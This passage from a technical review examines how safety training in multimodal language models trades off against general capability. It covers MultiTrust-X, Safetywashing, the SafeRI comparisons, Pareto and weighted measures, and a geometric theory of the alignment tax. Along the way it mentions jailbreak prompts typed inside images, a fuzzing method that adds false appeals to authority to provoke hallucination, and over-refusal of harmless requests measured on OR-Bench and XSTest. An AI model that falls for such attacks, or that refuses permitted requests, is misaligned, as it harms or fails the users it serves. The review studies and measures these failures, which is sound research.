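MultiTrust's truthfulness aspect overlaps with general capability. Zhang and colleagues define truthfulness as agreement with objective facts and deliberately go beyond hallucination, so their tasks include locating objects, comparing things and judging the order of events. Gemini-Pro recognised objects with 80.8% accuracy but located them correctly in only 8% of cases. Failure to locate objects is a lack of capability, whether or not the model also hallucinates.

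The MultiTrust-X paper uses this overlap to study how much general capability models lose through safety training. Zhang and colleagues take some of the truthfulness tasks as a stand-in for general capability, so the same tasks count towards trustworthiness when the team ranks models and towards capability when it analyses methods.

Researchers also classify POPE, the set of yes/no questions about objects, in different ways. Sun and colleagues used it as a capability test for LLaVA-RLHF but listed it in the same paper among earlier tests of hallucination. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues put POPE under hallucination and MME and MMBench under general knowledge, but their results table lists hallucination in a column headed "Capability". *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* treats POPE as a test of faithfulness to the image and uses MM-Vet to check that the model has kept its other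 abilities.

MME is usually a capability benchmark, but *Mask What Matters* (2026), like other papers, uses MME's four object subtasks as a hallucination test. A survey, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), also links these subtasks to object hallucination.

The disagreement is understandable, because a model can fail a question such as "Is there a chair in the image?" in two ways. It can claim an absent chair, which is a hallucination, or miss a chair that is there, which is a failure of perception. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so one can separate the two errors using the accuracy $a$ and the share of yes answers $u$:

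$$\text{present objects found}=a+u-0.5,\qquad \text{absent objects claimed}=u-a+0.5.$$

Reinforcement learning made the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF answer yes less often on POPE but barely changed its accuracy. The formulas imply that its rate of yes answers fell from 14.0% to 8.9% for absent objects and from 80.2% to 74.7% for present ones. The model became more trustworthy in the narrow sense but less perceptive, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in its accuracy. A paper that reports the two rates separately does not have to classify POPE as a measure of either trustworthiness or general capability.

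### The correlation across multimodal models

Zhang and colleagues compared the models' overall MultiTrust-X scores with their general capability scores from MME and MMBench. The Pearson correlation was $r=0.69$, where 1 means that all points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

A straight-line relationship with capability accounts for about 48% of the variance in trustworthiness ($r^2 = 0.69^2 \approx 0.48$). If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the more capable of two randomly chosen models will also be the more trustworthy in about 74% of cases.

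This figure may overstate how much capability itself contributes. Three of the seven truthfulness tasks draw on MME, so similar questions contribute to both scores. The leading proprietary models, from the GPT-4 and Claude families, also had extensive safety training, which Zhang and colleagues consider a plausible reason for their high trust scores. A developer that can build a capable model usually has the resources to make it safer too, which would produce a correlation even if capability had no effect on safety.

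The estimate is also imprecise. If the calculation included all 30 models and they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.84. But several of the models are variants of LLaVA-1.5, so they are not fully independent.

The team also examined how the ten parts of trustworthiness relate to one another. Truthfulness, avoiding toxic output and awareness of privacy show some correlation, possibly because all of them require the model to see accurately. Most of the other parts, including jailbreaking, bias and privacy leakage, correlate only weakly. These correlations make it unlikely that a single underlying ability explains all the scores, although they don't measure how each part relates to capability.

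Of two models that share the language model LLaMA-2, the one that was better at recognising risks in images was worse at refusing jailbreak prompts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, mPLUG-Owl2 recognised risks with 81.0% accuracy, against 42.9% for MiniGPT-4. But when the jailbreak prompts were typed inside images, mPLUG-Owl2 refused only 14.5% of them, while MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5%. They suggest that multimodal training improved perception but weakened the safety training that the language model had already received. GPT-4V did well on both tests (79.4% and 99.0%), so better perception does not have to make a model less safe.

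### Text-only safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked the same question about individual safety benchmarks for text-only language models, namely whether a higher score reflects progress in safety or simply a more capable model. "Safetywashing" is their name for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first gave each model a single capabilities score, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language understanding. For model $i$ the score is

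$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}w_j\,\frac{x_{ij}-\mu_j}{s_j},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the model's result on benchmark $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of all models' results on that benchmark. The fraction puts the benchmarks on a common scale. The weights $w_j$ come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination along which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models, this one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

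They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. They reversed scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising ordinary moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
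| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Coping with altered text | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | WMDP | −87.5% |

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues compared the capability benchmarks with one another and found a mean correlation of 67.5%. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is barely more distinct from it than another capability benchmark. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general capability or training compute.

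MultiTrust-X's 0.69 is hard to compare with that 67.5%, even though the numbers are close. The 0.69 is a Pearson correlation for an average over many tasks, and averaging removes noise that would weaken a single benchmark's correlation. The two studies also tested different models.

Their patterns agree in part. Tests of what a model knows or perceives tend to follow capability, while tests of how it responds to pressure or manipulation often do not. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on such a distinction without measuring. Their robustness results support the warning, since resistance to altered text rose with capability but resistance to jailbreaks did not. MultiTrust defines trustworthiness broadly, but even so its robustness tasks include AdvGLUE, an altered-text test that largely follows capability.

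A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Avoiding misconceptions is desirable even if every more capable model does it better. Ren and colleagues object to treating improvement that comes with capability as separate progress in safety, and recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability.

Ren and colleagues also discuss holding the model constant as a possible safeguard when testing a safety method, as alignment papers do when they compare an aligned model with its own base model. They consider this safeguard weak because later work often abandons it. It is also incomplete, since the training itself can make the model more capable. Reporting capability scores helps because, when hallucination falls, greater general capability is an unlikely explanation if those scores stay level but a possible one if they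 rise.

### Stronger reasoning without fewer hallucinations

The models in both correlation studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and questioned whether better reasoning still reduces hallucination. Their benchmark, UniHall, has 900 yes-or-no questions and 1,270 free-answer questions. It covers false statements about objects, false statements about facts, and mishandled instructions, such as going along with a misleading request.

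Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, automatically alters inputs to find failures. Here the program adds irrelevant text, false appeals to authority or distracting images while trying to preserve the meaning of the question. This raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 29.8% to 36.5%. The altered prompts were on average about 17 times as long as the originals, so part of the increase may come from length.

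The evidence for the claim about reasoning comes mainly from the unaltered questions. Zhou and colleagues say that Qwen3-VL-8B reasons better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it hallucinated more often (32.7% against 29.8%). GPT-5.2 also hallucinated more often than GPT-5 (27.7% against 26.0%). Zhou and colleagues describe these results as a dissociation between reasoning and factual grounding, and suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to make unsupported claims.

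These differences are small. The gap between the two GPT models is about 37 of the 2,170 answers, and the automatic hallucination verdicts matched human ones only 74% of the time. The measure also tends to penalise longer answers. In other pairs, the difference was reversed. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.2% against 32.8%), and turning on MiMo-VL-7B's thinking mode lowered its rate in both versions tested, by 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points.

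Across wider gaps in ability, the results are consistent with more capable models being more trustworthy. The GPT-5 models hallucinated in 26% to 28% of their answers, and the much older LLaVA-1.6 models in 44% to 47%. So although the study shows that a newer or better-reasoning model may not hallucinate less than its predecessor, it does not show that capability and hallucination are unrelated.

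The results for InternVL3.5 are more informative because UniHall includes versions of the same model from different stages of training. The table compares the pretrained version with the final one, which has also had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Model size | All hallucinations | Objects only | Going along with misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
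| 8B | 40.7% → 42.2% | 36.6% → 35.6% | 18.5% → 36.5% |
| 14B | 40.8% → 41.4% | 36.8% → 34.1% | 24.5% → 39.0% |
| 30B | 40.4% → 40.0% | 35.0% → 33.0% | 12.5% → 22.0% |
| 38B | 39.2% → 38.8% | 36.3% → 32.7% | 26.5% → 33.5% |

At all four sizes, training reduced false statements about objects but made the model more likely to go along with a misleading prompt. These two effects largely cancelled out, so the overall hallucination rate changed by at most 1.5 points. Hallucination in this wider sense therefore also covers more than one quantity, and testing only for invented objects would show an improvement in all four models.

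Zhou and colleagues call the loss of truthfulness that comes with training for helpfulness an "alignment tax", which reverses the term's usual meaning.

### From many models to one training step

Even if the two scores correlate strongly across models, one score would not be enough to judge an alignment method, because the correlation describes differences between models rather than the effect of changing one model. Suppose five models have the following scores, and the same safety training lowers each model's capability score by 5 points and raises its trustworthiness score by 10.

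| Model | Capability before | Trustworthiness before | Capability after | Trustworthiness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 48 | 35 | 58 |
| B | 50 | 46 | 45 | 56 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 55 | 72 |
| D | 70 | 51 | 65 | 61 |
| E | 80 | 63 | 75 | 73 |

Before training, the correlation between the two scores across the five models is 0.69, as in MultiTrust-X. Training moves the two scores in opposite directions in every model, but the correlation remains exactly 0.69 because every score in a column changes by the same amount.

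The best-fit line through the original scores rises by 0.35 points of trustworthiness for each point of capability. The training lowered capability by 5 points, so the line predicts a 1.75-point fall in trustworthiness, but trustworthiness rose by 10 points. The prediction would fail even if the original scores were perfectly correlated, because the training would move all five models together from the old line to a new one parallel to it.

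Zhang and colleagues found that safety training on VLGuard raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's overall trust score from 48.45 to 67.40. Its score for inherent deficiency, which includes tasks they use as a stand-in for capability, fell from 54.06 to 47.95.

The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the outcomes. Ren and colleagues found that it correlates with accuracy at 95.5% across chat models. This is because the score adds a term for accuracy to the error in the stated confidence. If a model always states confidence $p$ and is right with exactly that frequency, the confidence error is 0 and the remaining term is $p(1-p)$. A model that is right 60% of the time then scores 0.24 and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, where lower is better, although both state their confidence perfectly. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of adjusting a single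 model's confidence. If the model's accuracy stays the same, the score can isolate the difference in calibration, which an accuracy score would miss.

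## How the trade-off is measured

When an alignment method raises trustworthiness but lowers capability, the simplest measure of the trade-off is the loss in capability. Researchers can also relate that loss to the gain in trustworthiness, compare methods on both scores, track how the scores change across a method's settings, or combine them into one number. These measures can rank the same methods differently. SafeRI, a safety method from September 2026, is a useful example because its results cover seven versions of one model.

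### SafeRI and its rivals

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that already refuses most harmful requests and so needs correction in only a few answers. It freezes the model and adds a small classifier and a small LoRA adapter. At each step, the classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the adapter switches on for the next eight tokens and steers the answer towards a refusal or a safe alternative. The count restarts whenever the estimate exceeds 0.8 again. The correction begins one token late because the model has already computed the current token's logits by the time the classifier gives its estimate. While the adapter is off, the model computes exactly what the base model would.

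The classifier and the adapter both learn from SPA-VL, a public collection of safer and less safe answers to questions about images. AI agents located where each unsafe answer turned harmful and kept the text before that point. A stronger model then wrote a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. The classifier learns to recognise where the answer turns harmful, and the adapter learns to write the new ending.

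The team tested SafeRI on Qwen3.5-9B against the unmodified base model, SafeRI's adapter switched on for every token ("always-on"), DPO, and three existing defences that act while the model answers: SafeProbing, DTR and IMMUNE. The safety score is the average of five benchmarks, and the general score is the average of MMBench, MM-Vet and BLINK (a test of fine visual perception). Higher is better for both.

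| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Safety | General | Change in safety | Change in general | General points lost per safety point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.56 | 67.85 | | | |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 | +2.32 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Always-on adapter | 89.41 | 60.44 | +2.85 | −7.41 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 | +2.29 | −22.90 | 10.0 |
| SafeProbing | 88.07 | 57.23 | +1.51 | −10.62 | 7.0 |
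| DTR | 86.14 | 66.11 | −0.42 | −1.74 | no gain |
| IMMUNE | 82.32 | 61.90 | −4.24 | −5.95 | no gain |

All seven versions share a base model, and Ma and colleagues report using the same decoding and benchmark settings for the three outside defences as for SafeRI. They ran the outside defences themselves and had to adapt IMMUNE to the new model, so these defences may not have been run with their best settings.

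DTR's results also look odd, because its MMBench score rose from 69.44 to 83.00 while its MM-Vet score fell from 79.29 to 60.07. There is no obvious reason for a defence against harmful requests to improve multiple-choice answers by 13 points, and a difference in how the runs scored MMBench could explain the jump. If DTR's MMBench score had stayed at the base level, its general score would have been 61.6 instead of 66.1. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), by a different team, reports results for DTR on Qwen3-VL-8B. MM-Vet fell there too, from 64.4 to 58.4, but MME barely changed (2,390 to 2,389). These results support the direction of the MM-Vet change but show no large gain on short answers.

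### Capability change from the base model

The alignment tax in its usual sense is a subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it for text-only models as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score afterwards:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=C_0-C_m.$$

A method's tax is $C_0 - C_m$, where $C_0$ is the base model's general capability score and $C_m$ is its score after method $m$, so a positive value is a loss. On Qwen3.5-9B, the tax is 0.21 points for SafeRI and 22.90 points for DPO.

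*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as a sacrifice of general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. Subtracting the scores rightly leaves open whether there is a loss, because the result can be negative. SafeRI, for example, raised the general score of the smaller Qwen3.5-2B by 1.16 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, advises against assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

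The tax alone does not measure what the model gained. A method that changes nothing has a tax of zero, and DTR's tax of 1.74 looks modest, but safety also fell under DTR.

An average can also hide losses on particular tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, SafeRI lost 1.40 points on MMBench and 0.89 on MM-Vet but gained 1.68 on BLINK, so its average fell only slightly. On Qwen3.5-2B, the average rose because a 9-point gain on MMBench outweighed losses on the other two tests. That gain is puzzling because SafeRI cannot change an answer while its adapter is off. Either the adapter switched on for at least 9% of the MMBench questions, almost none of which should look dangerous, or the scoring differed between runs.

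Capability scores leave out other drawbacks of alignment. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, uses "alignment tax" for any extra cost of aligning a system, and distinguishes lost performance, development effort and delayed release. Alignment can also slow a model's responses. On 20 harmful requests, SafeRI took 8.9 seconds per answer, compared with 7.5 for the base model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that alignment also makes language models overconfident and their answers less varied, which an accuracy test would not detect.

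### Capability lost per point gained

Dividing the loss by the gain in trustworthiness gives a price:

$$\rho_m=\frac{C_0-C_m}{S_m-S_0},$$

where $S_0$ and $S_m$ are the safety scores before and after. SafeRI and DPO improve safety by almost the same amount, but DPO's price is about 110 times as high. Always-on pays 2.6 general points per safety point, 29 times SafeRI's price, for half a point more safety.

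The trade-off measure $\rho$ is meaningful only if safety rose and capability fell. A negative $\rho$ can mean either that both scores fell, as with IMMUNE (−1.4), or that both rose, as with SafeRI on Qwen3.5-2B (−1.0).

The ratio of general points lost to safety points gained is unstable when the safety gain is small. On Qwen3.5-4B, the always-on adapter lost 9.15 general points, close to its loss on the 9B model, but gained only 0.26 safety points, which gives a ratio of 35. If the gain had been half a point larger, the ratio would have been 12.

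The capability lost per point of safety gained also depends on which benchmarks make up the safety score. One of the five, XSTest, counts both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones as failures. The always-on adapter lowered the XSTest score from 90.50 to 81.33, so its average safety gain already reflected some of the lost usefulness. Without XSTest, that gain doubles to 5.86 points, and the capability lost per point of safety gained falls from 2.6 to 1.3 points.

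*SAHOO* (2026) uses a similar ratio in the opposite direction, for systems that repeatedly improve themselves. It divides the capability gained since the start by the accumulated drift away from aligned behaviour, so a high value is good. This ratio also grows without limit as the drift approaches zero.

One way to avoid the division is to fix the safety level in advance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives several measures of the burden of alignment, including the capability a model loses when a method brings it to a stated safety target. For a target of 88.5 on Qwen3.5-9B, the loss is 0.21 points with SafeRI, 7.41 with always-on and 22.90 with DPO, while SafeProbing misses the target. Only always-on reaches a target of 89. Canale also suggests converting the lost capability into an equivalent amount of training compute, which would make losses on different test suites easier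 to compare. The measure still omits losses outside the chosen suite. And unless each method can reach the target exactly, some methods' losses will include capability lost in exceeding it.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

A comparison of two methods needs no price at all if one is at least as good on both scores. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give the standard definition for any number of objectives. For safety and capability, method $a$ dominates method $b$ if

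$$S_a\ge S_b,\qquad C_a\ge C_b,$$

and at least one of the inequalities is strict. The Pareto frontier is the set of methods that no other method dominates. To move from one point on the frontier to another, a developer must give up some of one score.

Among the seven versions of Qwen3.5-9B, the frontier consists of the base model, SafeRI and the always-on adapter. SafeRI dominates the other four. The base model also dominates DTR and IMMUNE, so on these scores a developer would do better using no defence than using either of these. A table comparing only the defences would not show this, which is a good reason to include the base model in every comparison.

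Dominance doesn't require anyone to decide how many capability points a safety point is worth, so it can't be used to rank methods on the frontier. The always-on adapter is on the frontier because it is 0.53 points safer than SafeRI, although its general score is 7.20 points lower. Many developers would reject that trade-off.

Small differences can also decide which models are on the frontier. The base model is on it only because it scores 0.21 points higher than SafeRI on general capability. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.59 that Ma and colleagues found when they repeated the training with three random seeds.

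The frontier also depends on which versions a paper includes. Ma and colleagues tested a variant with the adapter in the first five layers of the network instead of the middle five. It scored 88.27 on safety and 68.22 on general capability, so it dominates the base model. They also list SafeWork-R1, a 72-billion-parameter model, at 90.11 and 65.00. Adding it would remove the always-on adapter from the frontier. But SafeWork-R1 started from a different base model, so its scores reflect both its safety training and the abilities it had before. A frontier over mixed base models can help someone choose a model, but it can't show which alignment method reduces general capability the least.

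### A curve from one adjustable setting

Each row of the SafeRI table reports one result, although most methods have a setting that developers can adjust, such as the amount of safety data, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, or the threshold at which a gate opens. Testing several values produces a curve that shows how much capability a method would lose for each additional point of safety.

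*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) provides such a curve for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its method, MoRAS, shifts the model's internal activations towards those that accompany refusals. Normally the size of the shift depends on a risk score between 0 and 1 for each request. To compute the score, MoRAS has the model briefly summarise the image, adds this summary and a safety instruction to the question, and measures how similar the first three tokens of the resulting answer are to typical refusals. For comparison, the team also applied a shift of one fixed size to every request. The attack success rates below are averages over the paper's five attack sets.

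| Steering strength | Average attack success rate | MM-Vet | MM-Vet points lost per point of attack success removed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 30.5 | |
| 0.25 | 39.3% | 30.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 23.9 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 2.8% | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Adapted to the request | 6.7% | 30.5 | |

At fixed strengths, the early reductions in attack success barely lower the MM-Vet score, but the last ones lower it sharply. The step from 0.5 to 0.75 removed 7 points of attack success and nearly 18 points of MM-Vet. Testing only the strongest setting would give an average loss of 0.53 MM-Vet points per point of attack success removed, which would hide this difference.

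The curve describes one way of steering the model and does not limit what other methods can achieve. The adaptive version dominates every setting in the table except 0.75, because it steers ordinary questions very little. However, it raised refusals from 23.4% to 27.7% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless text requests that resemble harmful ones, a drawback that did not show up in the MM-Vet scores.

Ma and colleagues also varied SafeRI's gate threshold, but for each value they reported only one average across MM-Vet and four of the safety benchmarks.

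| Gate threshold | Change in the combined average |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | −1.17 |
| 0.5 | −0.48 |
| 0.7 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | +1.46 |
| 0.9 | +0.89 |

These figures support the choice of 0.8, but they can't show how much capability the model loses with each increase in safety. At a threshold of 0.5, for instance, the average would fall by 0.48 whether the model had become less safe or less capable.

The team reported both scores for three settings of the number of tokens that the adapter stays on. With 4 tokens the model scored 88.84 on safety and 65.00 on general capability, with 8 it scored 88.88 and 67.64, and with 12 it scored 86.54 and 67.07. The 8-token setting scored highest on both, so these three points do not form a trade-off curve. At 12 tokens the safety score fell to the base model's level, although one would expect a longer correction to make the model safer. Three settings are too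 few to tell whether this drop is a real effect or noise.

Researchers can also draw a curve without retraining a model for each point. Hu and colleagues average a language model's weights from before and after alignment, varying the proportion of each. Some of the resulting models were more accurate than either original and recovered much of the calibration lost in alignment, so a straight line between the two originals would have underestimated what was possible. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) instead plots six checkpoints from each of two training runs, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO. Its "tax" consists of unintended shifts in a language model's other values, but the same procedure would work with capability scores.

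Hypervolume condenses a curve or frontier into one number. With two scores, it is the area of all score pairs above a chosen reference point that at least one method equals or beats on both scores. A larger area means a better set of options. *APEX* (2026), which applies the measure to vision-language generation, notes that the reference point affects what the hypervolume means. In the SafeRI example, with a reference of 80 for safety and 40 for general capability, the always-on adapter adds 10.8 units of area and SafeRI adds 16.7. With a reference of 86 and 60, SafeRI still adds 16.7, but the always-on adapter adds only 0.2.

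### One score for both

A weighted score settles every comparison by fixing the exchange rate in advance:

$$U_m=w\,S_m+(1-w)\,C_m,$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on safety. With equal weights, SafeRI scores 78.3, the base model 77.2, DTR 76.1 and the always-on adapter 74.9. DTR thus outranks always-on, although DTR made the model worse in both respects and always-on produced the safest of the seven versions. A reader who saw only the combined scores could not tell these two failures apart.

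Papers that use a weighted score can show how much the ranking depends on the weight $w$. SafeRI scores highest of the seven for any $w$ between about 0.08 and 0.93, so its lead holds across most weights. The base model scores highest below that range and the always-on adapter above it. A developer would have to value one safety point at more than 13.6 general points to prefer always-on to SafeRI. The ranking of DTR above always-on is more sensitive to the weight and reverses once $w$ exceeds about 0.63.

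Some reasonable compromises never get the highest weighted score, whatever the weight. Suppose method A scores 90 on safety and 50 on capability, B scores 80 and 58, and C scores 70 and 70. None dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. But B beats C only if $w$ is above 0.55 and beats A only if $w$ is below 0.44, so B never comes first. This happens because B lies below the straight line from A to C. Lu and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, training with fixed linear reward weights can't reach the parts of a frontier that curve inwards. They therefore change the weights during training.

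*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) instead uses the harmonic mean, $2SC/(S+C)$, because one very low score pulls it down sharply. A model that refuses everything, with a safety score of 100 and a capability score near 0, has an ordinary average of about 50 but a harmonic mean near 0. In the SafeRI example, switching to the harmonic mean lowers DPO from 66.9 to 59.7. DTR still scores higher than always-on, by 74.8 to 72.1, so it is still necessary to look at both scores.

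All these combinations start from averages over separate sets of prompts, so they don't show whether the same answer is both safe and helpful. If 60% of answers are safe and 60% are helpful, the share that are both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) therefore grades every answer for safety and helpfulness and counts only those that pass on both. On the prompts of MM-SafetyBench, this "Joint Success" rate was 30.3% for the base model and 0.3% for a version with VLGuard safety training. A model that is safe only because its answers are useless gets a low score. However, the rate covers only prompts related to safety, so a loss in chart reading or arithmetic would not affect it.

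### Young's geometric theory

The measures so far describe a trade-off after training. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to predict it before training from the model's internal representations. The theory treats the model's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space, and assumes that safety increases along one direction and each capability along its own. Alignment moves the point, and the trade-off between safety and a capability depends on the angle between their directions.

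With a single capability, the calculation needs only a few quantities:

- $v$ is the safety direction and $c$ the capability direction, both of length 1.
- $\alpha$ is the angle between them.
- $\delta$ is the shift that alignment causes. Its length is at most $B$, which plays the role of the penalty for drifting from the base model.

To a first approximation, the changes in the two scores are $\Delta S=v\cdot\delta$ and $\Delta C=c\cdot\delta$, that is, how far the shift reaches in each direction. Young defines the tax rate $\tau$ as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space of capability directions. For one capability this is

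$$\tau=(v\cdot c)^2=\cos^2\alpha.$$

To find the frontier, one splits the shift into a part along $c$, which changes capability, and a part at right angles to it, which does not. The first part has length $\Delta C$. The budget leaves at most $\sqrt{B^2-\Delta C^2}$ for the second, so the largest possible safety gain is

$$\Delta S=\Delta C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta C^2}.$$

This equation describes part of an ellipse. If capability must not change ($\Delta C=0$), the best safety gain is $B\sin\alpha=B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. With a budget of $B=10$, the theory gives the following values.

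| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with no change in capability | Change in capability at the maximum safety gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +10 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 8.7 | +5 |
| 90° | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 8.7 | −5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −10 |

At 120°, a developer can get 87% of the possible safety gain without losing capability, and getting the remaining 13% lowers capability by 5 points. This fits the common experience that alignment noticeably reduces capability only when it is extreme.

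The table also shows that the name "tax rate" can mislead. Squaring removes the sign, so 60° and 120° have the same rate, even though the safest model gains capability at 60° and loses it at 120°. Young describes a rate near 1 as an "entangled" regime, in which gains in safety reduce capability almost one for one, and places it at an angle near 0°. By the equation, however, safety and capability rise together at 0°, and the one-for-one loss occurs at 180°. The description does fit cases where safety means removing a dangerous skill, because the safety direction is then the reverse of the capability direction. The rate therefore measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, but the sign of $v\cdot c$ is also needed to tell whether improving one reduces the other.

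*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a training method for text-only reasoning models, removes any part of each safety update that points against the update that would improve reasoning. To first order, the safety updates then never reduce reasoning performance. Smaller losses can remain because performance does not change exactly linearly over a step of finite size. When the conflict is severe, the method removes most of the safety update.

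Young also divides the tax rate into two components. One arises because a model with limited dimensions has to store unrelated features in overlapping directions, and it shrinks as the model grows. The other reflects a real overlap between the skills and remains at any size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which requires a model of the reader's beliefs, as manipulation does. If the theory is right, the tax rate will fall with model size on some tasks but not on others, and measuring it for each task across a family of models would show where it falls.

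Preserving a capability can help alignment rather than restrict it, by improving the best achievable trade-off between two alignment goals such as harmlessness and helpfulness. For example, if better reasoning makes a model more helpful but less harmless, holding reasoning constant removes one cause of the conflict between these goals.

These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. The theory is linear and local, so it describes small changes to the base model, and Young expects large changes to rotate the directions. It describes average behaviour over many inputs, so it suits benchmark scores but not attacks designed to find the worst case. It also takes the safety direction as given. If that direction represents refusal instead of safety, a low tax rate only means that the model can learn to refuse with little loss of capability.

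Young proves the results mathematically and argues that they agree with five earlier findings, but reports no new experiments. Nobody appears to have tested the theory on multimodal models. Researchers could test it by measuring the directions in the base model, predicting which capabilities will suffer, and comparing the predictions with the scores after alignment.

The MoRAS curve roughly shows where the linear assumption fails. Under that assumption, pushing further in one direction changes both scores in proportion, so the capability lost per point of safety gained should stay constant. Instead, it rose from 0.04 to 2.6 as the steering became stronger. The test is imperfect because MoRAS steers each request in a slightly different direction and an attack success rate can't fall below zero. But a sixtyfold increase suggests that strong steering takes the model well outside the region that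 the theory describes.

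## What alignment training does to capability

Reported losses from alignment training range from nothing to about a third of a model's general capability score. Qwen3.5-9B lost about a third when trained with DPO in SafeRI's tests. The clearest evidence of what causes these losses comes from studies that start from one base model and change one part of the training at a time, such as a series of experiments in MultiTrust-X.

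### Eight methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B

Zhang and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with eight existing methods. RLAIF-V aims to reduce hallucination through preference training, and VCD through contrastive decoding. FARECLIP and SimCLIP replace the model's image encoder with one trained to resist subtly altered images. VLGuard is a dataset of about 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, and SPA-VL has more than 90,000 preference examples. ECSO and ETA act while the model answers. ECSO, for instance, checks whether an answer is harmful and, if so, replaces it with one based on a text description of the image.

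The table gives the average score over all ten parts of the benchmark and the individual scores for five of them. Higher is better for every score. "Inherent deficiency" covers recognising, locating and reasoning about what an image shows, so it is the closest to a capability score. "Misguided mistakes" covers errors caused by false premises and deceptive pictures.

| Method | Average | Inherent deficiency | Misguided mistakes | Adversarial attacks | Jailbreaking | Privacy leakage |
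|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.45 | 54.06 | 48.41 | 28.45 | 37.37 | 26.78 |
| RLAIF-V | 55.36 | 50.44 | 38.40 | 37.32 | 56.39 | 64.82 |
| VCD | 45.53 | 52.64 | 39.75 | 29.75 | 28.53 | 26.82 |
| FARECLIP | 50.24 | 45.56 | 35.29 | 75.00 | 45.40 | 27.46 |
| SimCLIP | 50.06 | 45.29 | 36.61 | 76.42 | 34.58 | 29.74 |
| VLGuard | 67.40 | 47.95 | 38.75 | 34.44 | 97.63 | 75.16 |
| SPA-VL | 66.03 | 48.05 | 40.31 | 29.57 | 91.82 | 99.32 |
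| ECSO | 50.92 | 51.89 | 38.37 | 31.01 | 59.20 | 34.77 |
| ETA | 55.49 | 51.10 | 39.02 | 32.05 | 74.14 | 58.87 |

RLAIF-V raised the average by 6.9 points, although both truthfulness scores fell. More than half of the rise came from the privacy leakage score, which is surprising for a method designed to reduce hallucination. Zhang and colleagues write that the two hallucination methods did not significantly improve resistance to harmful content. That is consistent with VCD's results, but RLAIF-V's jailbreaking score rose by 19 points.

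Although RLAIF-V's overall score for inherent deficiency fell, it scored 74.6 on basic perception, against 66.9 for the base model. Its scores on the remaining tasks, which include spatial and temporal reasoning, must therefore have fallen by more than enough to cancel this gain. A developer who tested only object recognition would have seen an improvement. The comparison assumes that RLAIF-V started from exactly the same weights as the base model in the table. Zhang and colleagues list it as a separate model, not as an addition to LLaVA-1.5, so a difference in earlier training could explain part of the change.

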